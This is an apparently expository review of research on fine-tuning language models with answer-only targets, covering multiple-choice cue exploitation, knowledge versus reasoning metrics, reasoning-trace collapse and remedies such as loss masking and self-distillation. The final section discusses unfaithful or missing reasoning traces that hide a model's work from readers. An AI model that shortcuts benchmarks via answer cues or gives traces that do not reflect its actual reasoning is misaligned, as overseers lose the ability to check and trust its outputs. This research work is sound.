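A model that knows 40% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest scores 55% on average. If it learns to rule out two wrong options on each question it would otherwise guess, it scores 70% without knowing any more answers. Ruling out options can take medical reasoning, but it can also rely on cues, such as an option worded differently from the others or a treatment that is often correct in the training set.

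Guessing helps less when questions have more options. MedXpertQA's text questions have ten, so blind guessing scores 10% on average. The smaller AlphaMed's score rose from 13.0% to 22.1%, which by the formula means k rose from about 3% to 13%. This is a large relative improvement, but the model still fails to solve most of the test.

Removing the answer options is a better check. Taveekitworachai and colleagues used a language model to turn four multiple-choice benchmarks into open-ended questions. They left out questions that couldn't be converted and had another model judge the answers. All the models below started as Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, and the scores are averages over the four benchmarks.

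| Model | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 13.4% | 43.2% |
| Untuned, asked for a chain of thought | 31.2% | 43.4% |
| SFT on written steps and multiple-choice answers | 39.6% | 48.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on multiple-choice answers | 39.3% | 46.3% |
| AlphaMed 7B | 40.5% | 9.5% |
| AlphaMed 7B, asked for a chain of thought | 37.5% | 24.5% |

The untuned model scored below random guessing on the multiple-choice questions, even though it answered 43% of the open-ended questions correctly, most likely because the scoring program couldn't find an answer letter in many of its replies. Reinforcement learning then raised its multiple-choice score by 26 points but its open-ended score by only 3. Most of the multiple-choice gain therefore came from better formatting, and a researcher who looked only at those scores could mistake it for a large improvement in reasoning.

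AlphaMed 7B, by contrast, had the best multiple-choice score in the table but answered fewer than one in ten open questions correctly, and asking for a chain of thought recovered only part of the drop. Training on multiple-choice answers doesn't have to cause this, because Taveekitworachai and colleagues used the same training questions for their own reinforcement learning and got 46.3% on the open questions. They suggest AlphaMed's longer training or different reward might be responsible, but when they varied both on a smaller scale, neither made much difference to multiple-choice accuracy.

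Researchers keep using multiple choice because letters are easy to score, whereas a correct open answer can be worded in many ways. When Chen, Cai and colleagues checked 200 judgements by hand, simple text matching was right about 70% to 75% of the time, compared with about 95% for GPT-4o. But language models also make errors as judges. Ren, Fan and colleagues had two versions of GPT-4.1 grade the same replies to open-ended health questions, and the scores were 24.7% and 42.0%.

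The answer keys have faults too. Some MedQA questions refer to a missing image, and others have more than one defensible answer. When Taveekitworachai and colleagues rescored lists of answers to 1,149 MedQA questions against a key with several expert-approved answers, 43 lists that had counted as wrong contained a valid answer. In PubMedQA's automatically generated training questions, the yes or no label depends on negation in the source text, so a model could learn to look for words such as "not" instead of weighing the evidence.

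Two tests would show how much a fine-tuned model depends on such cues. Researchers could show the model only the answer options, without the patient's case. Any score well above chance must then come from the options themselves. They could also shuffle the options and see whether the model still picks the same treatment. *Med-RLVR* includes neither test, so its explanation for the 8 points is untested.

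## When does training on answers add knowledge but not reasoning?

Training on answers adds knowledge when the answers contain facts the model hasn't learned and later questions test those facts. It adds little reasoning then, because a model can store a fact without training on the steps that lead to it. Knowledge is often enough, though, because many exam questions in medicine, history and insurance mainly test recall. On such questions, a model trained only on answers can match or beat one trained on written steps. Ordinary benchmarks can't easily separate gains in knowledge from gains in reasoning, since learning more facts also raises scores on questions that take several steps.

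### What an answer can teach

In *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025) illustrate recall with a question much like "Poisoning by which element causes blind staggers in livestock?" Training on the answer, selenium, can teach the model that fact, and perhaps the term "blind staggers". It also teaches a format, such as replying with one word or one letter. Over thousands of questions, the model can learn base rates too. If "none of the above" is almost never right in the training set, the model can gain points by never choosing it.

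Answer letters carry very little information. A choice among four options carries at most two bits, so the labels on MedQA's 10,178 training questions total at most about 2.5 kilobytes, roughly a page of plain text. The questions contain far more information, but the loss excludes their words, so training doesn't push the model to reproduce the facts in them.

Thapa and colleagues' example of a reasoning question describes a mechanic who becomes short of breath while repairing a tractor. He is pale and sweating, his pupils are contracted and he is wheezing. The model has to choose a treatment, which takes about three steps:

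1. The signs suggest too much acetylcholine, a chemical that carries nerve signals.
2. On farm machinery, the likely cause is an organophosphate pesticide.
3. The antidote is atropine, usually given with pralidoxime.

A model trained on the answer "selenium" should do better on rewordings of the first question but no better on questions about other elements. Training on "atropine" should help it with cases that look like the mechanic's, but the label doesn't include the reason atropine is right, so the model could lower its loss just by linking atropine to contracted pupils. Heroin also contracts the pupils, but an overdose calls for naloxone, so a model that relied on that link would answer a heroin overdose case incorrectly.

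### Facts about events the model had never seen

To test whether a model had learned new facts, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025. Their model, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, was pretrained before then, so it couldn't have known about them. The articles contained about 200,000 tokens, and GPT-5 wrote about five times as much text in questions and answers about them.

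They scored answers to direct questions in two ways. The strict score required every detail to be right, while the lenient one allowed omissions but no false statements. They also asked indirect questions that didn't name any of the events, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid in 2025.

| Method | Strict | Lenient | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 0% | 0% | 0% |
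| Further training on the article text | 9% | 37% | 7% |
| SFT on questions and answers | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 100% | 98% |
| Untuned model with the right article in its prompt | 91% | 100% | 100% |

SFT added knowledge, and the model could use much of it in a new way. To list the countries that needed aid, it had to combine facts from several articles. Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches specific answers without reliably making the facts part of the model's broader knowledge. That seems too harsh, since the model got 80% on indirect questions after SFT, although it scored 18 points below self-distillation.

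Self-distillation also had more information than SFT. It trains the model to match its own predictions when it can see extra material, which here included both the article and the answer. With the article alone, strict accuracy was 75%. With only the questions and answers, which SFT also had, it was lower still, compared with 80% for SFT.

The answers in this experiment also contained much more information than exam letters, because they stated facts in words and many questions required several pieces of information. An 80% score here doesn't mean that a model would learn nearly as much from a medical answer key of the letters A to D.

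Training on the articles gave the model all the same facts, but it could rarely produce them when asked. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) calls this kind of failure the Knowing–Using Gap. The study copies a model's activations from one layer to another during fine-tuning and checks whether the model then gives the right answer. If it does, the model had stored the fact where its later computation couldn't use it. The small models trained on invented facts had a similar problem with the second step of a question.

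### The Knowledge Index and Information Gain

*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) tries to score knowledge and reasoning separately by examining what a model writes before its answer. GPT-4o divides the chain of thought into t steps. For each step, it identifies the medical claim, retrieves the relevant passage from a collection of textbooks and judges whether the two agree. The Knowledge Index is the share of steps that pass:

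KI = (1/t) Σᵢ consistencyᵢ

Here consistencyᵢ is 1 if step i agrees with the textbook and 0 if it doesn't.

Information Gain measures how much the steps help to predict the right answer. A separate, untrained Qwen2.5 7B model reads the question Q and the first i steps, s₁ to sᵢ. It then assigns a probability to the correct answer A*, which has N tokens:

Pᵢ = Πⱼ P(A*ⱼ | Q, s₁, …, sᵢ)

The study converts this probability to perplexity, usually defined as PPLᵢ = Pᵢ^(−1/N), which is 1 when the model is certain of the answer and higher when it is less sure. Information Gain is the average fall in perplexity per step:

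ΔI = (1/t) Σᵢ (PPLᵢ₋₁ − PPLᵢ)

The study compared untuned Qwen models with 7 billion parameters to versions trained by SFT or by reinforcement learning.

| Measure | Untuned | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, Knowledge Index | 49.71 | 63.40 | 60.24 |
| Medicine, Information Gain | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Mathematics, Information Gain | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Mathematics, accuracy | 40.5% | 51.9% | 61.7% |

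There is no Knowledge Index for mathematics. The study concludes that SFT adds knowledge at the expense of reasoning, while reinforcement learning improves both.

The evidence about reasoning is weaker than it looks. In the formula for Information Gain, every perplexity except the first and last cancels out, which leaves

ΔI = (PPL₀ − PPLₜ) / t

So the score depends only on the perplexity at the start and end of the chain and the number of steps. If a chain lowers perplexity from 3.0 to 1.4, it scores 0.4 with four steps and 0.2 with eight. According to the study, SFT adds redundant steps, so longer chains could account for much of the fall from 0.39 to 0.22, even if they led to the answer just as well.

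Some of the reported averages also disagree. The study gives the rise in the Knowledge Index as both 6.2% and 13.69 points, the SFT model's medical accuracy as both 52.79% and 49.8%, and the average fall in Information Gain as both 38.9% and 37.1%. A table gives the SFT model's average Information Gain in medicine as 2.347 instead of 0.22. The larger figure covers five benchmarks, one of which scores above 9, while 0.22 matches the average of just MedQA, PubMedQA and MedXpertQA.

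The medical SFT data contained full chains of thought, so the study is only indirect evidence about answer-only training. Neither measure would work on a model that outputs a single letter, because there would be no steps to score. The study does support the view that SFT can make the medical claims in a model's reasoning more accurate without making each step more useful.

### How much steps help in different subjects

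If written steps barely help in a subject, a model loses little there by learning to answer directly. Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, measured this with 15 models on MMLU. They asked each question twice, once demanding only a letter and once asking for long reasoning. The reasoning gain is the difference in accuracy:

δ = A_slow − A_fast = δ_c − δ_o

δ_c is the share of questions that reasoning corrects, and δ_o is the share it changes from right to wrong. Qwen 7B answered 67.8% of questions correctly without reasoning. Reasoning corrected 36.5% of its wrong answers but made 11.4% of its right ones wrong, for a net gain of 4 percentage points.

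Averaged over the 15 models, reasoning raised accuracy by 19.0 points in mathematics, 11.5 in physics and 8.6 in chemistry, but only 0.5 in biology and medicine. It lowered accuracy by 1.4 points in history and 3.0 in political science. On separate benchmarks, the change in accuracy ranged from 20.9 to 40.2 points on MathQA and from −8.5 to 14.3 on MedQA. A likely reason for the smaller gains and the losses is that reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned, and it gives the model more chances to abandon a correct first answer.

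These results concern how untuned models answer. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference in training, in *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on questions about insurance theory in several formats. When the target included a chain of thought written by another model, accuracy rose from 77.8% to 78.7%. When the target's reasoning section was empty, accuracy rose to 80.9%. The 2-point difference is small, and they don't report repeated runs, but the model clearly didn't need written steps in the target to improve.

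On actuarial problems, however, which require calculations, training on 6,000 free-form reasoning chains raised accuracy from 46.7% to 60.2%, and training on the same number of standardised, linear solutions raised it to 71.0%. Zhu and colleagues didn't train a version on actuarial answers alone, so it's unclear how much of this gain the answers could have produced by themselves.

Thapa and colleagues trained a classifier to sort 12,609 medical questions from 11 sets by whether they mainly require knowledge or reasoning. It classed only 32.8% as reasoning questions, and the share varied greatly between sets.

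| Benchmark | Questions that mainly need reasoning |
|---|---|
| MedXpertQA | 68.3% |
| MedQA | 65.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, health and biology | 11.7% |
| MedMCQA | 8.5% |
| PubMedQA | 4.2% |
| GPQA, medical | 3.8% |

By this count, the out-of-distribution test in *Med-RLVR* consists mostly of recall questions, so its 8-point gap may reflect recall as much as reasoning.

The classifier agreed with expert labels 81% of the time, about as often as another medical expert did, but a rule based only on question length reached 72%. The classifier was trained on MedXpertQA, where reasoning questions tend to be long patient cases, so it may mislabel short but difficult problems as recall. That could explain why it labeled so few of GPQA's graduate-level questions as reasoning.

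### Where answers do as well as steps

Thapa and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on three medical datasets, with and without the reasoning. They scored the two groups of questions separately.

| Training data | Recall: answers | Recall: steps | Reasoning: answers | Reasoning: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| medical-o1 | 55.1% | 56.6% | 41.7% | 42.1% |
| MedReason | 55.1% | 54.9% | 44.4% | 41.2% |
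| m23k | 52.5% | 60.5% | 38.3% | 47.1% |

Training on answers alone worked about as well as training on reasoning steps with medical-o1, and better on the reasoning questions with MedReason. Training on steps worked much better with m23k. Its chains come from DeepSeek-R1 and are far longer than those in the other two sets, which come from GPT-4o. But m23k's chains improved recall almost as much (8.0 points) as reasoning (8.8 points), so the model may have learned medical facts from them as well as how to use those facts.

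The untuned model scored 48.4% on recall and 36.0% on reasoning when it answered directly, so answer-only training improved both. But prompting the untuned model for a chain of thought raised these scores to 56.9% and 40.7%, which beat all three answer-only models on recall and one of them on reasoning. Prompting alone could therefore achieve much of the gain from answer-only training.

The "answers" may also have contained some explanation. According to *Knowledge or Reasoning?*, each record in medical-o1 ends with a concise written response, which can include more than an answer letter.

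Industrial maintenance is another example. In *Fine-Tuned Thoughts*, Lin, Patel and Constantinides (2025) tested models on 2,667 multiple-choice questions about machines, such as which sensor would give early warning of a particular fault. They fine-tuned three 8-billion-parameter models on about 6,200 synthetic questions, with or without a written rationale.

| Model | Untuned | Answers | Rationale and answer |
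|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.1% | 45.9% | 51.1% |
| Ministral 8B | 26.4% | 51.8% | 44.0% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 33.0% | 38.1% |

Training on answers worked better for Ministral, while training on rationales worked better for the other two models. Lin, Patel and Constantinides tried two other styles of rationale with Ministral, but the best reached only 49.4%. Many of these questions require matching a fault with a sensor, which a model can learn as a fact, so it makes sense that training on answers alone can teach it a lot.

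Part of Ministral's large gain probably came from learning the answer format. Before training, it selected more than one option on 55% of the questions, which counted as wrong even if one of them was right. After training with rationales, it did so on 20%. The fine-tuned models also depended heavily on the wording of the test. When the researchers replaced the option letters A to E with P to T, or reworded the questions, the accuracy of the models trained on rationales fell by an average of 19 points for Llama and 14 for Ministral. Training a model on written reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee that it relies on that reasoning.

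Training on shorter replies can also make better use of limited compute. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, had one teacher model answer the same prompts with its reasoning mode on and off, then trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on each set. The reasoning traces were 5 to 20 times longer, so the same compute could instead train a larger model on the shorter replies. Across 18 benchmarks, training on the shorter replies usually gave the best or nearly the best accuracy for a given amount of compute. Reasoning traces justified the extra compute only on open-ended tasks and for models with at least 7 billion parameters. However, the shorter replies were ordinary instruction-following answers and could include some explanation.

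### A test that separates the two gains

A higher score on multi-step questions doesn't prove that reasoning has improved. Suppose a question requires k facts and the model knows each of them with probability p. When it knows them all, it combines them correctly with probability sₖ. If the facts are independent and lucky guesses are ignored, its accuracy is

Aₖ = pᵏ · sₖ

Learning more domain facts raises p, while improving reasoning raises sₖ. If training raises p from 0.8 to 0.9 and s₃ stays at 0.5, accuracy on three-step questions rises from 26% to 36% with no improvement in reasoning. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) warns of a related problem with SFT on question–answer pairs, where a better answer format or a shortcut can be mistaken for better reasoning.

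Researchers can hold the facts fixed by writing one-, two- and three-step questions from the same small set of facts. Asking which drug treats organophosphate poisoning takes one step, while the mechanic's case takes three. They should also test each fact separately, before and after training, and compare multi-step scores only on questions for which the model knew every fact both times. Any improvement on those questions can't come from learning the facts.

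Next, researchers can keep the steps of the mechanic's case but change the facts, by inventing a poison, its symptoms and its antidote and putting these in the prompt. An improvement should carry over to the invented poison if it came from better reasoning, but not if it came from memorised pharmacology.

Two studies have supplied missing information in this way, though neither set out to measure the effects of answer-only training. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026) gave models exactly the facts they lacked for each question. On programming and mathematics questions, this often helped little or lowered accuracy, so missing facts weren't the only obstacle. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) compared supplying facts with supplying guidance on how to solve the problem. Both helped, but the guidance generally helped more. However, both kinds of text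 were written for the specific problem, so some of the guidance may have come close to giving away the solution.

Finally, researchers should score the model with and without a written chain, both before and after training, and include some open-ended questions.

| Result after answer-only training | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The model knows more single facts, but does no better on multi-step questions whose facts it already knew | Domain gain from facts |
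| Multiple-choice scores rise, but open-ended scores don't | Domain gain from answer format or base rates |
| Multi-step scores rise even when the facts are fixed, and also with invented facts | Reasoning gain |
| Direct answers improve, but answers after a written chain get worse | Domain gain, with some loss of written reasoning |

Thapa and colleagues' comparison covers only part of this test because their recall and reasoning questions involve different facts. Shenfeld and colleagues' indirect questions come closer because they are about the same disasters as the direct ones. Sorting the indirect questions by how many events each combines, and asking them with and without a chain of thought, would show whether the 80% score falls as the number of steps grows.

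## What happens when a reasoning model is fine-tuned on answers alone?

The model often stops writing out its reasoning, or starts a chain of thought and never finishes it. Its accuracy can rise on questions like those in the training data while falling on others. Small changes to how developers train on the same answers prevent much of that loss, which suggests that the model usually still has the ability but has stopped using it. Some models also write worse reasoning steps, which these changes do less to prevent.

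### How a model learns to skip its reasoning

A reasoning model writes its chain of thought (also called a reasoning trace) between two markers, then writes its response to the user. An ordinary question-and-answer dataset has no reasoning to put between the markers, so developers either leave the trace empty, with the closing marker straight after the opening one, or omit both markers.

Suppose the model gives the closing marker a probability of 0.001 right after the opening marker. On a target with an empty trace, that one token adds about 6.9 to the loss. The response differs from question to question, but the empty trace is the same in every target, so every example trains the model to close the trace immediately. The model can fit such a target for the pens problem by closing the trace before writing anything in it, without forgetting that 4 × 12 is 48.

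As with the mathematics models trained on bare answers, a drop in accuracy can mean that the model writes its steps less often or that it writes worse ones. Let v be the share of replies with a complete trace, r the accuracy of those replies, and d the accuracy of the rest. Overall accuracy is

A = v · r + (1 − v) · d

Suppose a model gets 90% of problems right when it writes a reasoning trace and 50% when it answers directly. If fine-tuning reduces the share of problems where it writes a trace from 100% to 40%, its accuracy drops from 90% to 66%. A model that still wrote a trace for every problem but made more mistakes in them could also score 66%.

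### Evidence from before reasoning models

Instruction tuning, which is SFT on many kinds of task phrased as instructions, can be done with or without chains of thought. According to *Abstraction-of-Thought Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2024), the widely used Flan collection included chains for a small subset of its tasks, to improve models' performance when a prompt asked for steps. A later dataset, the CoT Collection, added chains for the remaining tasks and covered 1.84 million examples.

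Fine-tuning without chains of thought doesn't always do harm. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes fine-tuning models this way on examples whose labels are arbitrary symbols. Performance with chain-of-thought prompts stayed mostly the same, except for Flan-PaLM-8B, which did much worse on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks, but no worse on MMLU. The researchers couldn't explain the difference.

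Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found more widespread damage. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on MedQA, GSM8K or CosmosQA, a set of questions about everyday situations, and tested the models on all three sets and on MedMCQA. The training targets included steps only for GSM8K, where training on bare answers had failed to improve accuracy. They measured chain-of-thought accuracy with prompts that asked for numbered steps before the answer, so those results mostly reflect how good the steps were, not whether the model wrote any.

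With these prompts, all three models became less accurate on GSM8K, and Llama lost more accuracy than GPT-4 across the four tests. In one test problem, a trader buys wheat at $20 a bag, pays $2 a bag for transport, sells it at $30 a bag and makes a profit of $400. The original Llama calculated a profit of $8 a bag and correctly answered that the trader sold 50 bags. A fine-tuned version still wrote out steps, but it ignored the transport cost and got 40, then changed its answer to 29 and repeated that number over and over.

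Lobo and colleagues also tested faithfulness, or whether the written steps influence the answer. They cut off each chain of reasoning after 25%, 50% or 75% of its steps and asked the model for an answer. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the later steps. After training on MedQA or CosmosQA, Llama's answers generally changed less often, so its steps had become less faithful. The GPT models' faithfulness barely changed, although many of GPT-4's steps seemed to have little influence even before fine-tuning.

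### A reasoning model trained on medical answers

Shenfeld and colleagues, whose experiment on new facts showed that SFT can add knowledge, also fine-tuned a reasoning model, Olmo-3-7B-Think. They trained it on about 20,000 medical questions whose target answers had no chain of thought. They then tested the model on 1,000 open-ended clinical questions, with GPT-5-mini judging the answers.

Accuracy fell from 31.2% to 23.5%, and the average reply shrank from 4,612 tokens to 3,273. Shenfeld and colleagues interpret this as a collapse in reasoning depth. But the average doesn't show whether every trace became 29% shorter or 29% of the replies had almost no trace while the others stayed the same length. It also doesn't show whether the model finished its traces.

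### Counting the traces that survive

Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, measured v directly. Their valid-reasoning rate is the share of replies with a complete, non-empty trace that a program can separate from the response. They sort the other replies by whether the trace is empty, missing or truncated (started but never closed).

The researchers fine-tuned four open reasoning models on 2,674 chemistry questions in three passes. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Each target contained an explanation followed by the answer, but no separate reasoning trace. They tested the models on 256 questions each from the same chemistry set, GSM8K and EvalPlus, a programming benchmark. This table shows the results before and after training, with each model's default way of handling a target without a trace.

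| Model | Chemistry accuracy | Chemistry valid traces | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K valid traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.9% → 54.1% | 73.0% → 0% | 95.3% → 79.5% | 98.4% → 60.2% |
| Nemotron-7B | 34.0% → 53.5% | 73.0% → 0% | 94.5% → 92.4% | 100% → 99.4% |
| Llama-R1-8B | 32.4% → 54.5% | 57.4% → 0.2% | 85.9% → 69.9% | 93.8% → 58.6% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 23.8% → 19.9% | 83.6% → 59.2% | 96.5% → 41.4% | 99.6% → 44.9% |

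On chemistry, three of the models almost completely stopped writing traces while their accuracy rose by 19 to 25 points. Qwen3-8B wrote valid traces for only about 10% of the chemistry questions after 400 of the 2,000 training steps, and for none after 700.

Some of the accuracy gain came from finishing more traces. Before training, Qwen3-8B failed to complete its trace on 27% of the chemistry questions and got no credit for them. It answered 39.6% of the rest correctly. At that accuracy, finishing every trace would have raised its score by about 11 points, compared with the 25 it gained after training. The true contribution is probably smaller, because the questions it couldn't finish were probably harder.

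After the chemistry training, Qwen3-8B was still right 98% of the time on GSM8K when it wrote a valid trace. Twist and colleagues interpret a drop in valid traces, with stable accuracy when the trace is valid, as a sign that the model has stopped reasoning aloud but still can. GPT-5-mini judged 94 of 100 valid GSM8K traces from before the training to be correct, and 92 of 100 from after.

Their figures also show that almost all the accuracy Qwen3-8B lost on GSM8K came from traces that it started and never finished. After training, 21.7% of its replies had an empty trace and 18.2% had a truncated one. Olmo's results show that truncated replies scored no points in this experiment, because every invalid reply from Olmo on GSM8K was truncated and its valid replies account for all its correct answers. By subtraction, Qwen3-8B was right on about 93% of the questions where it left the trace empty.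 It had probably learned from the chemistry explanations to put its working in the response instead.

Llama-R1-8B got worse at reasoning even when it kept writing valid traces. When Twist and colleagues trained it on targets with an empty trace instead of no markers, it wrote a valid trace for every GSM8K question, but its accuracy fell from 85.9% to 70.1%. The choice of format had the opposite effect on Qwen3-8B, which kept valid traces on 96% of GSM8K questions and lost no accuracy when the targets had no markers. Developers can easily overlook the target format, and the model's default was sometimes the more harmful one.

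The effect occurs in more than one subject and model size. Qwen3-14B also stopped writing traces on chemistry questions. When Twist and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics or programming, it lost most of its traces in the subject it was trained on. Lower learning rates delayed the loss, but the models also learned less chemistry. After chemistry training, the programming test was the least affected, which suggests that models partly learn which kinds of question to answer without a trace.

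*GRADE* (2026) reports a similar failure in a model that assesses the replies of AI tutors. Before fine-tuning, the thinking mode made almost no difference. After fine-tuning with LoRA, one of the model's scores was 0.72 with thinking off and 0.22 with it on. With thinking on, the model left its trace empty and wrote solutions to the mathematics problems instead of the required labels.

### Changing the loss or adding traces

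The simplest remedy is to keep the empty trace in the training text but leave it out of the loss, so that the model isn't trained to close the trace early. Twist and colleagues also tried computing the loss on the response alone, which leaves out the question as well. For comparison, they gave GPT-5-mini each question and its answer, had it write a short account of the reasoning, and used that account as the trace in training. These are the results for the model that the remedies helped most clearly and the one they helped least.

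| Training | Qwen3-8B: chemistry accuracy | Valid traces | GSM8K accuracy | Olmo-3-7B: chemistry accuracy | Valid traces | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 73.0% | 95.3% | 23.8% | 83.6% | 96.5% |
| Standard | 54.1% | 0% | 79.5% | 19.9% | 59.2% | 41.4% |
| Empty trace left out of the loss | 42.8% | 81.4% | 96.5% | 20.7% | 61.9% | 64.8% |
| Only the response scored | 45.1% | 83.0% | 96.5% | 31.8% | 71.3% | 49.8% |
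| Traces written by GPT-5-mini | 50.8% | 99.2% | 96.7% | 10.9% | 23.6% | 21.1% |

Both changes to the loss prevented the damage to Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with almost no overhead, but the model learned less chemistry, possibly because it was trained to answer after an empty trace and tested on answering after a long one. With traces from GPT-5-mini, it learned nearly as much chemistry as in standard training and kept almost all its traces.

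Training on the same traces made Olmo much worse. The model left 78% of its GSM8K traces unfinished, and in the run that Twist and colleagues examined, none of these had reached the length limit. Olmo's template always opens a trace, so after standard training the model might write its explanation and answer there and stop without closing the trace. But GPT-5-mini's traces included closing markers, so this can't be the whole explanation. Twist and colleagues suggest that the reinforcement learning in Olmo's earlier training might interact badly with SFT, but they didn't test this.

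With every remedy, Llama-R1-8B wrote valid traces on at least 99% of GSM8K questions, but its accuracy was still 8 to 18 points lower than before training, so preserving the traces is not enough to preserve the model's reasoning.

Training on another model's traces is a risky remedy in general. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026), Huang, Yang and colleagues found that training Qwen3-8B on a stronger model's programming solutions lowered its scores on two benchmarks by 3% and 10%. They attribute the drop to the difference in style, and the scores rose when Qwen3-8B wrote the stylistic parts of the text itself. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), results varied widely across 55 pairings of 11 teacher models with 5 students.

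Sometimes it helps to include reasoning traces in the training text without training the model to reproduce them. In *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents*, Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models to answer questions by calling tools such as search functions and databases. They trained on the same 1,000 examples with and without the reasoning tokens in the loss. The table shows how often each model gave a final answer within eight turns.

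| Training | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None, with thinking on | 41.0% | 53.5% |
| Reasoning tokens left out of the loss | 59.5% | 86.0% |
| Reasoning tokens included in the loss | 35.0% | 17.5% |

These figures count any final answer, right or wrong. The best model got only about 10% of the numbers in the reference answers right, so leaving out the reasoning tokens did far more to help the models finish than to help them answer correctly. The larger model trained on the reasoning averaged 6.7 tool calls per question, against 4.0 for the version not trained on it, so it may often have run out of turns. Ouajdi and colleagues note that another model wrote the reasoning to explain tool calls a program had already made. Such text may be a poor guide to choosing the next call.

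### Self-distillation

Shenfeld and colleagues avoid the mismatch in style by having the model learn from its own replies. Their method, self-distillation, uses two copies of the model, a student and a teacher. It also uses a set of demonstrations, which here are the written answers in the training data. Each round of training has five steps.

1. The student reads the question and writes its own reply, including a trace.
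2. The teacher reads the question and the demonstration, with an instruction to give its own response and include its thinking.
3. The teacher doesn't write that response. It goes through the student's reply and, at each position, computes a probability for every possible next token.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's.
5. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's, so that it keeps up as the student improves.

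Write x for the question, z for the demonstration and y for the student's reply. The loss is

L = Σₜ KL( student(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ‖ teacher(· | x, z, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. Shenfeld and colleagues derived the method with the two sets in one order but got the best results with the order reversed.

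In the pens problem, suppose the student adds the 8 broken pens instead of subtracting them. The teacher has the right answer in its prompt, so it should give the minus sign a higher probability at that point, and training then corrects that token. The student is never trained to reproduce the demonstration, so a demonstration of one short sentence doesn't push it to write one short sentence.

On the medical questions, self-distillation raised Olmo's accuracy from 31.2% to 43.7%, while SFT on the same data had lowered it. After self-distillation, replies averaged 4,180 tokens, only 9% shorter than before training. So the model could learn from the same data and still produce long reasoning traces.

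Self-distillation takes about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long, because the student writes a reply to every question. It also depends on the teacher using the demonstration well. On the chemistry questions, self-distillation did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, but beat it by 4 points with the 7-billion-parameter model and by 7 points with the 14-billion-parameter model. Shenfeld and colleagues also found it hard to turn a model that didn't write chains of thought into one that did, so the method is better at preserving reasoning than at creating it.

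Fine-tuning a reasoning model on answers alone can even damage its reasoning. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, used a similar method on mathematics, with a teacher that had the full worked solution. One model's AIME score fell by about 40%. A teacher that has the solution expresses little uncertainty, and the student learns to write the same way without having the solution. When the model had a full solution, it used words such as "wait" and "maybe" about 9 times per reply, compared with 183 without one.

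The damage was smaller when the teacher had only the final write-up of the solution, without the chain of thought before it. The model then still used such words about 160 times per reply. This may be why self-distillation barely shortened Olmo's medical replies, since those demonstrations had no chains of thought either.

Uemura and Suzuki (2026), in *Learning without Overwriting*, offer a theory of why self-distillation preserves earlier abilities. They model reasoning as a path through a graph and give the teacher a hint that identifies only the difficult moves. In their model, self-distillation changes the probabilities only at the points where those moves begin, while SFT on a full path changes them at every point and can overwrite earlier learning. But a bare answer doesn't identify the difficult moves, so the theory supports self-distillation without fully explaining the medical result.

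Neither Shenfeld and colleagues nor Twist and colleagues compared self-distillation with leaving the trace out of the loss. Olmo-3-7B would be a good model for that comparison, because both teams used it and changes to the loss protected it poorly. For a model like Qwen3-8B, changing the loss takes so few resources that it makes sense to try it first.

### What readers of the trace lose

An empty reasoning trace can't be used to check a model's work, and the usual scores may not reveal the problem. Qwen3-8B's chemistry accuracy nearly doubled while its traces disappeared. Twist and colleagues therefore recommend that developers report the valid-reasoning rate alongside accuracy whenever they fine-tune a reasoning model.

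A high rate doesn't make the traces trustworthy. Twist and colleagues warn of "false confidence" if people take a complete trace as evidence of sound reasoning. They checked the surviving traces but didn't test whether those traces influenced the answers. Lobo and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that they did, because fine-tuned Llama often gave the same answer after most of its steps were removed.

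Some remedies could make this harder to notice. GPT-5-mini was given the answer before it wrote its traces, so a model trained on them may learn to justify answers instead of working them out. Self-distillation from full solutions removes many expressions of doubt that could alert a reader to a weak step. Developers could check for both problems by cutting the model's traces short before and after fine-tuning and comparing how often its answer changes.

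## Why can reinforcement learning teach reasoning from the same answers?

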